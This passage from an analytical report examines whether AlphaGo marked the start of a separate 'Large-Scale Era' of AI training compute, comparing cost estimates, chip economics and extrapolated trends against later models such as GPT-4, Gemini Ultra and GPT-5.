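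Removing them also eliminates most of the awkward 30-fold drop in the large-scale group after 2017. Without them, the early period ends near AlphaZero, at 2 to 3 × 10²² FLOP, only two or three times the level where the later line starts. Training compute still doubled roughly every five months from AlphaGo Fan to AlphaZero, compared with every 8.7 months afterward, though a growth rate estimated from two endpoints is unreliable.

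### What is left without them

The jump in the record survives, at about 300-fold. AlphaGo Fan and AlphaGo Lee are still there, and they came first.

Some large systems had nothing to do with Go. Google's Neural Architecture Search used about 200 times as much compute as the ordinary trend, which was a little over 10¹⁹ FLOP in November 2016. Google released GNMT, a neural translation system, in September 2016. If AlphaGo Master used 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP, and that was 22 times as much as the largest earlier system, the previous record was about 7 × 10²¹ FLOP, and GNMT probably held it.

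At least four systems were well above the ordinary level before Master appeared. All four came from Google or DeepMind, which Google had owned since 2014. This fits the idea that a company with a great deal of hardware had begun to run much larger projects. It is weaker evidence of a change among companies in general, because most early examples outside Google were smaller. Neural Architecture Search was one of Sevilla's borderline cases.

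### "Non-central examples of modern machine learning"

In 2024 Epoch AI gave two reasons for leaving out Master and Zero. One was that they distort the frontier trend, which the comparisons above largely support. The other was that they are "non-central examples of modern machine learning", since they are game-playing systems that were trained with intensive reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from rewards) and used most of their compute to simulate games.

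Applied consistently, the second reason would rule out other systems too. AlphaZero is also a game-playing system that spent most of its compute on self-play, but Epoch AI did not list it among the exclusions. AlphaGo Fan and Lee relied partly on self-play, and Neural Architecture Search used reinforcement learning and spent its compute on trying out small networks. Without all of these, GNMT would be the only one of the four early systems left, and the class could hardly have begun in 2015. Epoch AI's choice makes more sense as a test of how much two outliers affect a trend than as a rule about which systems count.

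The reason has also become weaker, because by 2026 reinforcement learning was a standard stage in training leading language models. In this stage, a model attempts many problems, such as mathematical questions or programming tasks, and developers adjust it to make successful answers more likely. As in AlphaGo Zero, the system generates its own training data, which takes compute.

AlphaGo Zero used nearly 500 times as much computation to generate its data as to learn from it, but the ratio is normally much lower. A language model needs about one forward pass to write each token (a word or part of a word), and learning from that token takes the equivalent of three. If developers train on everything the model writes, generation takes about a quarter of the operations in this stage of training. If they keep only one attempt in ten, it takes about three quarters. To match AlphaGo Zero's ratio,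 they would have to keep only about one attempt in 1,500, or add a search that uses a comparable amount of computation.

The share of total training compute used to generate data also matters. Suppose half of a language model's training compute went to reinforcement learning and developers kept one attempt in ten for training. Generation would then take about 38% of the total, compared with more than 99% for AlphaGo Zero. Developers seldom publish how much of their compute goes to reinforcement learning, so its share is uncertain for most leading models. If the share is large, reinforcement learning is a poor reason to exclude the AlphaGo systems, although AlphaGo Zero would still be an extreme case of generating data.

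Classification could also hide the similarity. Epoch AI records fine-tuning, the further training of an already trained model, in a separate column from training compute. It classifies training as fine-tuning if the developers describe it that way or if a distinct phase clearly uses a pretrained model. Some reinforcement learning in language models could meet that definition and be left out of the main figure, while AlphaGo Zero's counts in full because it started from a random network. AlphaGo Master learned from human games before it began self-play, so one could argue that most of its compute was fine-tuning under the same rule.

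## Whether company spending broke from its earlier path

A company can do a bigger training run without spending more overall, because chips improve and because it can put into one run what it used to spread over many. Sevilla and colleagues nevertheless attribute the large-scale systems mainly to money, calling the change "a drastic departure in funding".

### Three estimates that fall over time

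They cite three rough outside estimates of training costs: $35 million for AlphaGo Zero in 2017, $12 million for AlphaStar in 2019 and $4.6 million for GPT-3 in 2020. These figures don't fit the claim well. Costs need not keep rising after a single step up in budgets, but such a step wouldn't explain why the estimates fall nearly eightfold in three years, even though GPT-3 used about as much compute as AlphaGo Zero.

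Much of the fall comes from the prices used in the estimates. The figures for AlphaGo Zero and GPT-3 both multiply chip time by an on-demand cloud price, the rate for renting chips by the hour without any commitment, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023). The GPT-3 estimate multiplied the hours that one Nvidia V100 would need at 25% utilisation by $1.50, the hourly price at the cloud company Lambda. The AlphaGo Zero estimate used a price for Google's TPUs that was about 20 times the price of a graphics processor on Google's cloud.

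Cloud prices overstate what a company pays to use its own chips, because they include the provider's profit. In August 2022 Google Cloud took 55% off the price of its newest TPUs for customers who committed to three years, and presumably it still made money. DeepMind was part of the same group, so it didn't need to rent at retail prices. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) report in *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* that, for frontier models in general, cloud prices give costs about twice as high as estimates based on owning the hardware.

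The choice of method even decides whether costs rose or fell between the two systems:

| Method | AlphaGo Zero (2017) | GPT-3 (2020) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-demand cloud prices | $35 million | $4.6 million | Down 7.6-fold |
| Compute at the average price of graphics processors | $1.5 million | $0.7 million | Down 2-fold |
| Value lost by the chips during the run, plus electricity | $0.6 million | About $1.8 million | Up 3-fold |

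The middle row comes from Epoch AI and the last from Cottier and colleagues, who published the AlphaGo Zero figure in the first version of their paper. They put GPT-3's hardware cost over its whole development at $4 million. Dividing this by 2.2, their median ratio of total compute to final-run compute, gives about $1.8 million for the final run.

The highest and lowest cost figures for AlphaGo Zero differ by a factor of nearly 60, but they may describe the same hardware. In 2017, Wired reported that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, said the system trained on hardware that cost as much as $35 million. Epoch AI takes this to be the purchase price and expects that the company also used the chips for other work.

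The later study's prices make this reading plausible. Cottier and colleagues estimate that a first-generation TPU cost Google about $5,500, or $11,000 with its share of the server and network. If the 40-day run used about 2,700 TPUs, as the search time per move suggests, buying them with that equipment would have cost about $30 million. The researchers assume that hardware loses 28% of its value each year as better chips appear. By mid-2017 the two-year-old hardware would have lost half its value, and over the 40 days it would have lost another 3.5% of what remained, or about half a million dollars.

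The larger sum reflects a change in budgets only if Google bought the chips for AlphaGo. Otherwise, the run used chips the company already had and cost about a year and a half of one researcher's pay (the median in the same study is $330,000 a year). A research team could choose to do such a run without any change in company policy.

These low estimates are uncertain. Epoch AI thought its own estimate of $1.5 million for AlphaGo Zero was too low, and that the true cost might be nearer $17 million. Cottier and colleagues also checked their method on two language models whose developers had published cost information. Meta's records imply that OPT-175B cost about $2 million, while the method gave $0.7 million and cloud prices gave $1.5 million. BLOOM, an open model from the BigScience project, probably cost about $1.2 million, which is between the estimates from the method and from cloud prices.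 For models trained on TPUs, the researchers say their estimates could be off by a factor of five either way. Even five times $0.6 million is less than a tenth of the figure in the 2022 paper.

### Dollar costs before and after 2015

To see whether spending left its earlier path, one needs costs from before 2015 as well. Epoch AI estimated them for 124 systems from 2009 to 2022, mostly from the same database as the 2022 paper, with this formula:

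cost = training compute ÷ (operations per second per dollar × utilisation × working life of the chip)

It assumed 35% utilisation and a working life of two years. It used the average trend for graphics processors, whose operations per second per dollar double about every two and a half years. It also fitted a separate line to 25 large-scale systems, including those in the 2022 paper and five newer ones chosen by eye.

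| Systems | Period | Number | Growth in cost a year (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 2009 to 2022 | 124 | 3.2x (2.8x to 3.7x) |
| All | 2009 to August 2015 | 23 | 3.5x (2.2x to 5.6x) |
| All | September 2015 to 2022 | 101 | 2.8x (1.9x to 4.1x) |
| Large-scale | October 2015 to 2022 | 25 | 1.6x (1.3x to 2.5x) |

In October 2015, the large-scale line starts at about $30,000, while the line for all systems is at about $30. This thousandfold gap is not strong evidence of a break in spending, because the formula divides compute by a smooth trend in compute per dollar. Any jump in compute therefore produces a jump in estimated cost, whatever the company actually paid. If a developer suddenly got much cheaper chips and used more compute on the same budget, its estimated cost would still rise.

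Epoch AI concluded that spending on the largest runs was growing more slowly than spending on milestone systems as a whole, although AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero lower the estimated growth rate for the largest runs here too.

The rows for all systems make a general leap in spending in September 2015 unlikely. If the average project's cost had jumped sharply then, a single line through the whole period would be steeper than the lines for the two halves, but its slope lies between theirs. The intervals are wide enough to allow a threefold jump, which is roughly what would result if a quarter of systems moved to much larger budgets. This agrees with the proposal, in which only some projects changed.

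Epoch AI also made a second set of estimates, using the prices of the actual chips for 48 systems trained on Nvidia hardware. This set comes closer to measuring what companies spent, and it excludes AlphaGo. GNMT, Google's translation program of September 2016, stands out. It cost an estimated $300,000 to train, more than 1,000 times the trend line. No system in the sample cost more until GPT-3 in 2020, which cost an estimated $1.1 million but was only about 130 times the trend line.

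GNMT is better evidence of a change in spending than AlphaGo Zero, because Google trained it on chips that anyone could buy, for a product that people use, but it is only one system. The growth rate in this sample falls from 6.9x a year before September 2015 to 2.2x a year afterwards, but this is also weak evidence because the earlier figure is based on only nine systems.

The larger study by Cottier and colleagues cannot show whether spending broke from its earlier path, because its sample begins on 1 October 2015. They chose that date because the 2022 paper dated the start of the Large-Scale Era to then. Among 41 frontier models, the cost of the final training run grew 2.4x a year up to the end of 2023 (90% interval 2.0x to 2.9x), and estimates based on cloud prices gave almost the same rate. Without the models trained on TPUs, growth was about 3x a year. Excluding those models removes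 AlphaGo from the early years, which raises the estimated growth rate, but it also removes Google's later models, so the difference does not show the effect of AlphaGo alone.

The study could not have found a break near 2016 because it had no earlier costs to compare. Its estimates do make AlphaGo Zero look less unusual in cost than in compute, where it was so far ahead that its record stood for years. Cottier and colleagues kept the system in their original sample of 45 models and called it the most expensive of its time, at $600,000. If the record had grown 2.4x a year from there, it would have reached about $70 million by March 2023. GPT-4, which OpenAI released that month, cost an estimated $40 million, so AlphaGo Zero was not far above the path that later models followed.

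### Better chips, more chips and longer runs

The difference between those two pictures is largely Google's hardware. Google does not sell its TPUs, so in 2015 it could buy computation at a price that other developers could not get:

| Chip | Release | Peak speed (trillion operations a second) | Price | Speed per dollar (K80 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia K80 | November 2014 | 8 | $5,000 | 1 |
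| Google TPU, first generation | May 2015 | 92 | About $5,500 to Google | 10 |
| Nvidia P100 | June 2016 | 19 | $5,700 | 2 |
| Nvidia V100 (32 GB) | March 2018 | 125 | $11,500 | 7 |
| Nvidia A100 | May 2020 | 312 | $15,000 | 13 |

The dates and prices come from Cottier and colleagues. They put the TPU's price between $2,650, its estimated manufacturing cost, and $11,300, the price of a comparable Nvidia chip, so its performance per dollar was between 5 and 22 times that of the K80. The TPU reached this performance using 8-bit integers, which suited generating games but not most training at the time.

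New chips explain more of the jump in compute for AlphaZero and AlphaGo Zero than higher spending does. The effect is clearest when comparing AlphaZero with Neural Architecture Search, two projects with known hardware. Neural Architecture Search ran on 800 graphics processors for 28 days, or 22,400 chip-days, and used 2 to 3 × 10²¹ FLOP. AlphaZero's games of Go took 5,000 TPUs about 34 hours, or 7,100 chip-days, and used about 2 × 10²² FLOP. AlphaZero used roughly eight times the compute in a third of the chip time. If AlphaGo Zero ran on 2,700 TPUs, it used about 100 times as much compute as Neural Architecture Search but only five times as much chip time.

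New chips cannot explain the scale of Google's late-2016 systems that ran on graphics processors. Neural Architecture Search used at least eight times as many chips as most large projects of 2014 to 2016, and Nvidia's P100 offered only about twice as much computing per dollar as the K80, so a run on that scale required much more spending than usual. The run's length also added to its cost. A company that already owns its chips can lengthen a run more easily than it can add chips, because it doesn't have to buy anything extra, but it can't use those chips for other work in the meantime.

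Epoch AI attributed about 40% of the growth of frontier runs since 2018 to larger numbers of chips. Among the five largest models at any time, the share was nearly half. The results changed little when Epoch AI started the analysis in 2017 or 2019, though chip speed grew somewhat faster in the data starting in 2017.

Chip time, the number of chips multiplied by the length of the run, has grown about 2.6x a year since 2018, which roughly matches the 2.4x annual growth in cost. Company budgets for the largest runs were clearly rising in those years. This breakdown doesn't cover 2015 and 2016, when budgets supposedly broke from their earlier path.

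A company could also have paid for a huge run out of an unchanged research budget by running fewer experiments. Epoch AI found that final training runs make up a small share of research computing spending at OpenAI and the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax, which suggests that there is usually room to do this. Without a similar breakdown for Google in 2015 and 2016, outsiders cannot tell whether the company spent more on research or concentrated its spending in fewer projects. Either would produce flagship systems, but only an increase in total spending would break from the earlier path.

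### Companies and universities

Companies took over the largest runs during this period. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) covers 650 notable models and examines those that ranked in the top quarter for compute among models of their time. Universities alone produced about 65% of these high-compute models in the early 2010s and about 10% in the early 2020s. Industry teams alone have produced most of them since 2017, including about 81% in 2022. Collaborations have accounted for about a fifth since 2012.

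This measure fits the question well, because large-scale systems also make up about a quarter of those in the 2022 paper after 2016. Industry also became dominant close to the date of the proposed break. But companies' share of the largest systems can rise without any change in how much they spend on each one, if universities fail to keep up with a trend that was already rising.

The shift also seems to have begun before AlphaGo. In *The De-democratization of AI*, Ahmed and Wahed (2020) examined 171,394 papers from 57 computer science conferences and found that large technology firms had participated more since the rise of deep learning in 2012. They attribute the widening gap between these firms and less prestigious universities to unequal access to computing power. Paper counts are a much rougher measure than the training of the largest systems, but they suggest that companies were building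 up research, and probably hardware, for several years before 2015.

Besiroglu and colleagues also found that, among 2,333 papers from the 2021 NeurIPS conference, a leading meeting in the field, teams with industry authors reported hardware about five times as powerful as other teams did. The difference was much greater among the largest models. ProtT5-XXL, a protein model trained on supercomputers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, was the largest self-supervised model (one that learns from unlabelled data) from a team led by academics, but it used less than 1% of the compute of the largest industrial model.

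So the typical company project was not vastly better equipped than a university project, though a few company projects were. A separate class of flagship budgets at companies would produce this pattern, but so would a wide spread of company budgets, because the largest projects in two groups can differ far more than the averages.

Companies' share of notable models in more recent years would need careful interpretation. According to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, a model now qualifies as notable if it cost more than one million dollars to develop. Few universities can spend that much, so this rule adds company models to the count.

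### Who trained the large systems

"Companies" is too broad a word for the early years. The table below lists systems that clearly belong to the large-scale group, either because of their compute or because researchers placed them there, and the borderline cases in the 2022 paper. It does not cover the whole group.

| | October 2015 to December 2017 | 2018 to mid-2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Clear cases | DeepMind: AlphaGo Fan, Lee, Master and Zero, AlphaZero. Google: GNMT | DeepMind: AlphaStar, Chinchilla. Google: PaLM, Parti, Minerva. OpenAI: GPT-3. Microsoft and Nvidia: Megatron-Turing NLG. Meta: OPT-175B |
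| Borderline cases | Google: NASv3. Carnegie Mellon University: Libratus | Google: T5-3B, GShard, Switch. OpenAI: OpenAI Five, iGPT-XL, DALL-E. Nvidia: Megatron-LM. Microsoft: Turing NLG. Huawei: PanGu-α. Naver: HyperCLOVA. University-led: ProtT5-XXL |

All six clear cases before 2018 come from one corporate group, and five are successive versions of one research programme. Sevilla and colleagues count seven large-scale systems up to December 2017, so these six omit at most one. There would hardly have been any early large-scale systems without DeepMind's decision to pursue Go and the hardware Google could give it.

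The bootstrap treats each system as an independent draw, including five AlphaGo programs. DeepMind's choice to continue one successful project made all the later versions likely, so the five programs are not independent evidence of what companies would spend. The intervals for the large-scale trend are therefore narrower than the evidence justifies, especially for the years up to 2017.

The borderline cases weaken the link with companies a little further. Libratus and ProtT5-XXL came from university teams, one from each period, so the class would include university models if the threshold were slightly lower. Public supercomputers can evidently also support very large runs without the prospect of revenue.

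A change of regime still need not involve many firms, because only a few organisations could obtain thousands of chips and their decisions were bound to determine what the largest runs looked like. A more reasonable test than the number of firms is whether the new level of spending outlasted the project that introduced it, and whether other developers adopted it.

Up to 2017, large-scale spending had mostly not spread beyond Google, which was behind GNMT and the architecture search, the main large runs outside Go. By 2020 OpenAI had trained GPT-3, and Microsoft and Nvidia had trained systems that were at least borderline large-scale. Huawei, Naver and Meta followed in the next two years. Epoch AI counted many more systems costing between $100,000 and $4 million from 2019 to 2022 than before. Some of that increase is ordinary growth, since Epoch's cost trend line for all systems had reached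 $80,000 by the end of that period, but the number of developers also grew.

The costs are therefore best explained by Google and DeepMind breaking from the usual spending path in 2015–16, helped by unusually cheap chips, and other companies starting to spend on a similar scale around 2019 or 2020. If the Large-Scale Era means a change in how the industry set its budgets, AlphaGo came about four years too early to mark its start.

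## Whether the separate class persisted after 2022

By 2022 several companies were training systems on a scale that only Google and DeepMind had regularly reached before 2018. Sevilla and colleagues had no data beyond February 2022, so later systems can be used to test their fitted trends. If the largest runs belonged to a separate class with its own slower growth, the trend fitted to that class should have continued. The extrapolations in this section are this report's own unless otherwise credited.

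### The 2022 lines, extended

The large-scale line stood at 6 × 10²³ FLOP in February 2022 and doubled every 10.7 months. OpenAI released GPT-4 13 months later, when the line would have reached:

6 × 10²³ × 2^(13/10.7) ≈ 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP

By December 2023, when Google released Gemini Ultra, then its largest language model, the line would have reached 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that the two models took 2 × 10²⁵ and 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 14 and 20 times the line's values.

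Comparing GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra with the line is a little unfair, because they were the largest systems of their time and the line follows a group's average. But this explains only part of the gap. The scatter around the large-scale line was 0.4 to 0.5 orders of magnitude, so the largest of ten such systems would typically use four to six times the average compute. Megatron-Turing NLG, the largest system at the end of 2021, used only two to three times the line's value.

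A fairer test uses the line that Sevilla and colleagues fitted to record-setting systems, which ended at 10²⁴ FLOP:

| Projection | March 2023 (FLOP) | December 2023 (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Large-scale line, doubling every 10.7 months | 1.4 × 10²⁴ | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
| Large-scale line at the fast end of its interval, 7.9 months | 1.9 × 10²⁴ | 4.1 × 10²⁴ |
| Record-setting line without AlphaGo Master and Zero, 7.5 months | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 7.6 × 10²⁴ |
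| Growth of 4x a year from GPT-3 (Epoch AI) | 1 × 10²⁵ | 4 × 10²⁵ |
| Growth of 5x a year from GPT-3 (Epoch AI) | 3 × 10²⁵ | 8 × 10²⁵ |
| Estimated compute of GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra | 2 × 10²⁵ | 5 × 10²⁵ |

Even the record-setting line falls short by a factor of six or seven. The figures for GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra are uncertain because neither company published its training compute, but better-documented models were also far above the large-scale line. Epoch AI estimates from parameter count and dataset size that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. That is roughly ten times the extended line's value of about 4 × 10²⁴ for July 2024, when the model came out.

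So the slow growth of the large-scale group did not last. The separation between the largest systems and ordinary ones is a different matter. If we extend the regular-scale line at its own rate, it reaches 9 × 10²² FLOP in March 2023 and 2.7 × 10²³ in December. GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra were each about 200 times above it, whereas Megatron-Turing NLG had been 80 to 100 times above it in October 2021. The lower line is also an extrapolation, but its growth of 4.1x a year is close to the 4.4x that Epoch AI measured for all notable models from February 2022 to May 2024. (That interval is very wide, from 1.5x to 11.8x.)

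If both fits had held, the two lines would have converged. They were 1.5 OOMs apart in early 2022, with the upper one rising by 0.34 OOMs a year and the lower one by 0.61. The gap would have shrunk by 0.27 OOMs a year, so the lines would have met around mid-2027, at about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Gemini Ultra passed that level in 2023, more than three years before an average large-scale system was projected to reach it.

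### Growth from GPT-3

A simpler projection by Epoch AI was more accurate. It started from GPT-3, at 3 × 10²³ FLOP in May 2020, and applied growth of 4x or 5x a year to get the figures in the table. These are within a factor of two of the estimates for GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. From the same starting point, the large-scale group's doubling time of 10.7 months would have given only 2.6 × 10²⁴ and 4.6 × 10²⁴ respectively, so the growth rate accounts for most of the difference.

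This is a retrodiction, and Epoch AI chose the growth rate after seeing the answer. The rates it measured using only data up to June 2020, 3.2x for notable models and 6.9x for frontier models, imply 8 × 10²⁴ to 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP for March 2023 and 2 × 10²⁵ to 3 × 10²⁶ for December. Both ranges contain the right answer, but their upper ends are about nine and fifteen times their lower ends, so getting it right was not very hard.

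The choice of GPT-3 as the starting point matters at least as much, because growth looks steady only if we start after the long stall in record compute. AlphaGo Zero had used about the same amount of compute as GPT-3 two and a half years earlier. Had the record grown 4x a year from AlphaGo Zero, it would have reached nearly 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP by March 2023, more than 20 times the estimate for GPT-4.

A forecaster in early 2022 could still have predicted later records fairly well by starting from the current record, Megatron-Turing NLG's 10²⁴ FLOP, and applying the growth rate of regular-scale systems instead of the large-scale rate. This would have given 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP for March 2023 and 2 × 10²⁵ for December, within a factor of about three of the actual records. The forecast doesn't require a second trend with its own slope, though it is compatible with a second group of systems that use more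 compute and whose compute grows equally fast.

Growth within individual companies was also faster than the 2.2x a year implied by a doubling time of 10.7 months. Epoch AI tracked the largest models at each of three companies up to May 2024 and found growth of 5.3x a year at OpenAI, 4.9x at Google DeepMind and 7.1x at Meta. The intervals are wide, but their lowest value is 2.5x. The five flagship GPT models alone grew 10.9x a year, although with so few models the true rate could be anywhere from 4x to 63x. The periods measured begin between 2012 and 2017, so they include years before and after the 2022 fits.

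### How language models reached the top

The large-scale trend line may have been so flat because the kind of system at the top changed during the period it covers. Go programs made up most of the group up to 2017, while language models dominated the top by 2021. AlphaGo's training compute grew several hundredfold in two years. Language models mostly used much less compute at the time, and took a few years to reach AlphaGo Zero's level.

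Epoch AI found that the training compute of notable language models grew 9.5x a year from June 2017 to May 2024 (90% interval 7.4x to 12.2x), more than twice the rate for notable models of all kinds. Among the ten largest language models at any time, however, growth slowed to about 5x a year around June 2020, close to the release of GPT-3. This slower rate was similar to that of the largest models in general.

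This break is somewhat better supported than the 2018 slowdown in the frontier. Allowing one change of slope improves the BIC by 15 points and cuts the prediction error from 0.51 to 0.42, while allowing the 2018 slowdown barely reduced the error for the frontier. The date of the break is less certain, with an interval from April 2019 to December 2021. A line with a jump fits about as well as a change of slope, and gives later growth of 6.7x a year.

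Epoch AI started with the Transformer in June 2017 because it had only 21 compute estimates for earlier language models, and that starting date makes the climb look tidier than it was. One of those earlier models was probably GNMT, Google's translation program, which came out nine months before the Transformer and seems to have held the record for training compute. Some language work was therefore already at the frontier in 2016. The models that started below it were mostly the new Transformers and the research systems around them.

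Even so, a rise of this kind can make a plot of all fields look like two trends. Go programs and language models both grew faster than 2.2x a year during their own rise. But a line that begins among AlphaGo programs and ends among language models of about the same size will be nearly flat in the middle, however fast each field was growing. A forecaster who extended that line past 2022 was projecting a shift from one field to the other that had already ended.

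Combining systems from different fields could also produce some of the gap. Sevilla and colleagues fitted separate lines to vision, language, games and everything else. By early 2022 the language line was at 2 × 10²³ FLOP, compared with 6 × 10²¹ for vision and 7 × 10²¹ for everything else. An average language model therefore used about 30 times as much compute as an average system in either of the other two groups, which matches the gap between the large-scale and regular-scale lines on that date.

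The match is partly luck, because the line for language models includes small models as well as large ones, and the regular-scale group contains many language models. Still, the 2022 data could appear to form two groups simply because one branch of research had come to use far more compute than the rest. This explanation works less well for 2016, when the unusually large systems included Go programs, a translator and a program for designing neural networks. Looking for separate groups within one field would avoid the problem, and the same researchers later found only a small gap in compute among language models.

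### How the definitions changed

Epoch AI no longer uses Z-scores to separate large-scale systems from regular-scale ones. As of June 2026, its documentation defines frontier models as those in the top ten by training compute when released, and large-scale models by a fixed threshold of 10²³ FLOP.

The replacement happened in steps. By spring 2024, Epoch AI was using a threshold of 10²³ FLOP to track large-scale models. Its update on compute trends, with data to May 2024, introduced the definition of frontier models as the top ten by training compute. The Epoch AI database used the top five in April 2025 but had returned to the top ten by September. An Epoch AI analysis of training times also uses the top five, but only among language models. The choice of cutoff hardly affects growth rates, but it does affect how many of a company's models count as frontier models.

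Epoch AI chose the top-ten rule for practical reasons, mainly because it is simpler and less sensitive to outliers and small models. Epoch AI also notes that its fixed threshold matches one used in some regulatory frameworks, which makes the threshold useful for policy but has nothing to do with when a separate class began.

The new meaning of "large-scale" is almost unrelated to the old one. Of the six systems up to 2017 that clearly belonged to the old group, only AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero used more than 10²³ FLOP. AlphaGo Fan, the proposed first member of the class, used less than a hundredth of that. The regular-scale trend line, if extended, crosses 10²³ FLOP around April 2023, so an average milestone system since then would count as large-scale under the new meaning.

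The number of models above the threshold rose accordingly. Epoch AI counted two in 2020 and more than 40 released in 2023. Its *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) puts the total at 324 or more by May 2025. This growth does not show that a separate class was expanding, because a single rising trend would also push more and more models past a fixed threshold.

Epoch AI seems to have stopped using the Large-Scale Era as a distinction, though it never formally withdrew it. Its database page still names the 2022 paper, whose title refers to three eras, as the origin of the dataset. However, its 2024 update treats the large-scale systems as part of one changing frontier, citing the slow growth that the 2022 paper found among them as suggestive evidence that the frontier had slowed. The update's conclusion mentions that growth changed around 2010, but does not mention a new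 era from 2015.

### Models just below the largest run

If a separate class still existed, there should be relatively few models in the range between it and the ordinary ones. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, counted how many notable models came within 0.5, 1 and 1.5 OOMs of the largest run, in order to check a forecast of how many models compute-based regulations would cover. Subtracting each count from the next gives the number in each band:

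| Distance below the largest run | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.5 OOMs | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 to 1 OOM | 4 | 15 | 11 | 6 |
| 1 to 1.5 OOMs | 4 | 8 | 6 | 6 |

No year has an empty band, but the counts for 2021 and 2022 give the two-class view some support. In those years, the lowest band has only about half as many models as the one above it, whereas on a single bell curve the number should keep rising from the largest run down towards the average. The dip is about one order of magnitude below the record, which is also roughly where the boundary between two groups would have been, judging by the 2022 lines.

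But missing data could easily explain the dip. Kumar and Manning warn that the database covers a smaller share of models further below the frontier. In 2025 Epoch AI counted only 156 of the 324 models above 10²³ FLOP as notable. If the lowest band in the table is missing half its models, the true numbers for 2021 and 2022 would be about 16 and 12, and the dip would disappear. By 2023 the three bands are nearly equal even without a correction.

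Kumar and Manning also plotted the share of all training compute that went to models below a given size, for each year from 2017 to 2023, with both axes logarithmic. A wide gap in model sizes would appear as a flat stretch, because raising the size limit through the gap would add no models. They found an approximately straight line every year, with a slope close to one. This slope means that models ten times larger received about ten times as much compute in total, so there were about as many models in each tenfold size range as in the next.

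This pattern is hard to reconcile with two well-separated groups. It is also a problem for the simplest version of the single-spread view, a bell curve, which would have far more systems near its middle than near its top. Kumar and Manning say it is unclear which standard distribution fits the data, if any does.

Epoch AI examined the distribution from 2010 to 2024 and found a few models near the largest run and many well below it, with no clear trend in the shape from year to year. If a new class had permanently changed the field in 2015, we might expect the shape to have changed then. However, the yearly distributions are noisy, so using the 2017 distribution instead of the 2010 one can change the projected number of models by a factor of two.

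Over the whole period, the median year had three models with more than a tenth of the compute of the largest. The number rose quickly from 2019 to 2024, which fits spending evidence suggesting that other companies began to train at Google's scale around 2019 or 2020. A record-setting run is therefore less isolated now than AlphaGo Zero was in 2017.

### The top of the list in 2025

By June 2025 there were more than 30 known models above 10²⁵ FLOP, and developers had announced about two a month during 2024, according to Epoch AI. A list of 33 of them by Epoch AI gives figures for 25:

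| Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Number of models |
|---|---|
| 1 to 2 × 10²⁵ | 9 |
| 2 to 4 × 10²⁵ | 10 |
| 4 to 8 × 10²⁵ | 4 |
| 0.8 to 1.6 × 10²⁶ | 1 (Claude Opus 4) |
| 1.6 to 3.2 × 10²⁶ | 0 |
| 3.2 to 6.4 × 10²⁶ | 1 (Grok-3) |
| No figure | 8 |

The list has fewer models at higher levels of compute. xAI's Grok-3 used about three times as much compute as Claude Opus 4, Anthropic's largest model on the list. This lead is unremarkable, because the largest of 20 systems drawn from the single bell curve described earlier would typically lead by a factor of four. However, the list covers more than two years, during which the largest training runs kept growing, so it doesn't show the distribution at any one time. It also excludes models below 10²⁵ FLOP, so it cannot reveal a gap below that level.

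The estimates are too rough to rule out a gap higher up. Epoch AI rates only nine of the 25 figures as high-precision. It inferred compute for many of the others from their benchmark scores, based on how scores relate to compute in models of known size. In tests on models with known compute, this method was off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Errors of that size could easily hide a narrow gap or make a false one appear.

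The compute estimate for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, depends heavily on the method. The list gives 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, apparently based on the model's benchmark scores. In its study of OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI preferred hardware evidence and estimated that the model trained on 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. At a third of the H100's peak speed of about 10¹⁵ operations a second, that comes to between 1 × 10²⁶ and 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. GPT-4.5 could therefore belong in the row that is now empty, or even beside Grok-3.

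### Flagship models that are not the largest

GPT-5 is harder to fit into the 2022 scheme, in which a large-scale system was a company's flagship, trained with a budget that ordinary projects did not get. Each earlier generation of GPT had used about 100 times as much training compute as the one before. But GPT-5 probably used less than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025).

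The explanation lies in the two stages of training. In pre-training, a language model learns from an enormous amount of text. Post-training then adjusts the model to be more useful, and had usually taken about a hundredth as much compute. From around September 2024, new methods for training models to reason made extra post-training much more productive. Epoch AI estimates that these methods let developers cut pre-training compute about tenfold and still get the same performance. As a rough illustration, a company could cut its pre-training spending from $200 million to $20 million while still spending $2 million on post-training.

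OpenAI could have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks this would have required more experiments, data and time than the company could spare while competitors were releasing better programming models. OpenAI probably still used more compute to develop GPT-5 than GPT-4.5 when experiments are included, because its spending on research computing was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. GPT-5 looks smaller by training compute because that measure excludes experiments.

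OpenAI was not alone in this. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most leading models used less than three times its compute, while the largest runs grew about 5x a year. The biggest models, such as Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, were not clearly the best. The case for a separate class depended on a link between a model's size and its purpose. That link is weaker now that a company can make its most important model without trying to train its largest.

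Hardware limits may also have contributed. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, estimated that OpenAI had about 500,000 chips at the start of 2025, and that a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take at least 200,000 of them. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, he said that tying up about half the company's chips for three months would be irresponsible, because OpenAI also needed them to serve customers and run experiments. He expected no new pre-training run of that size until 2027.

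### What outsiders can still measure

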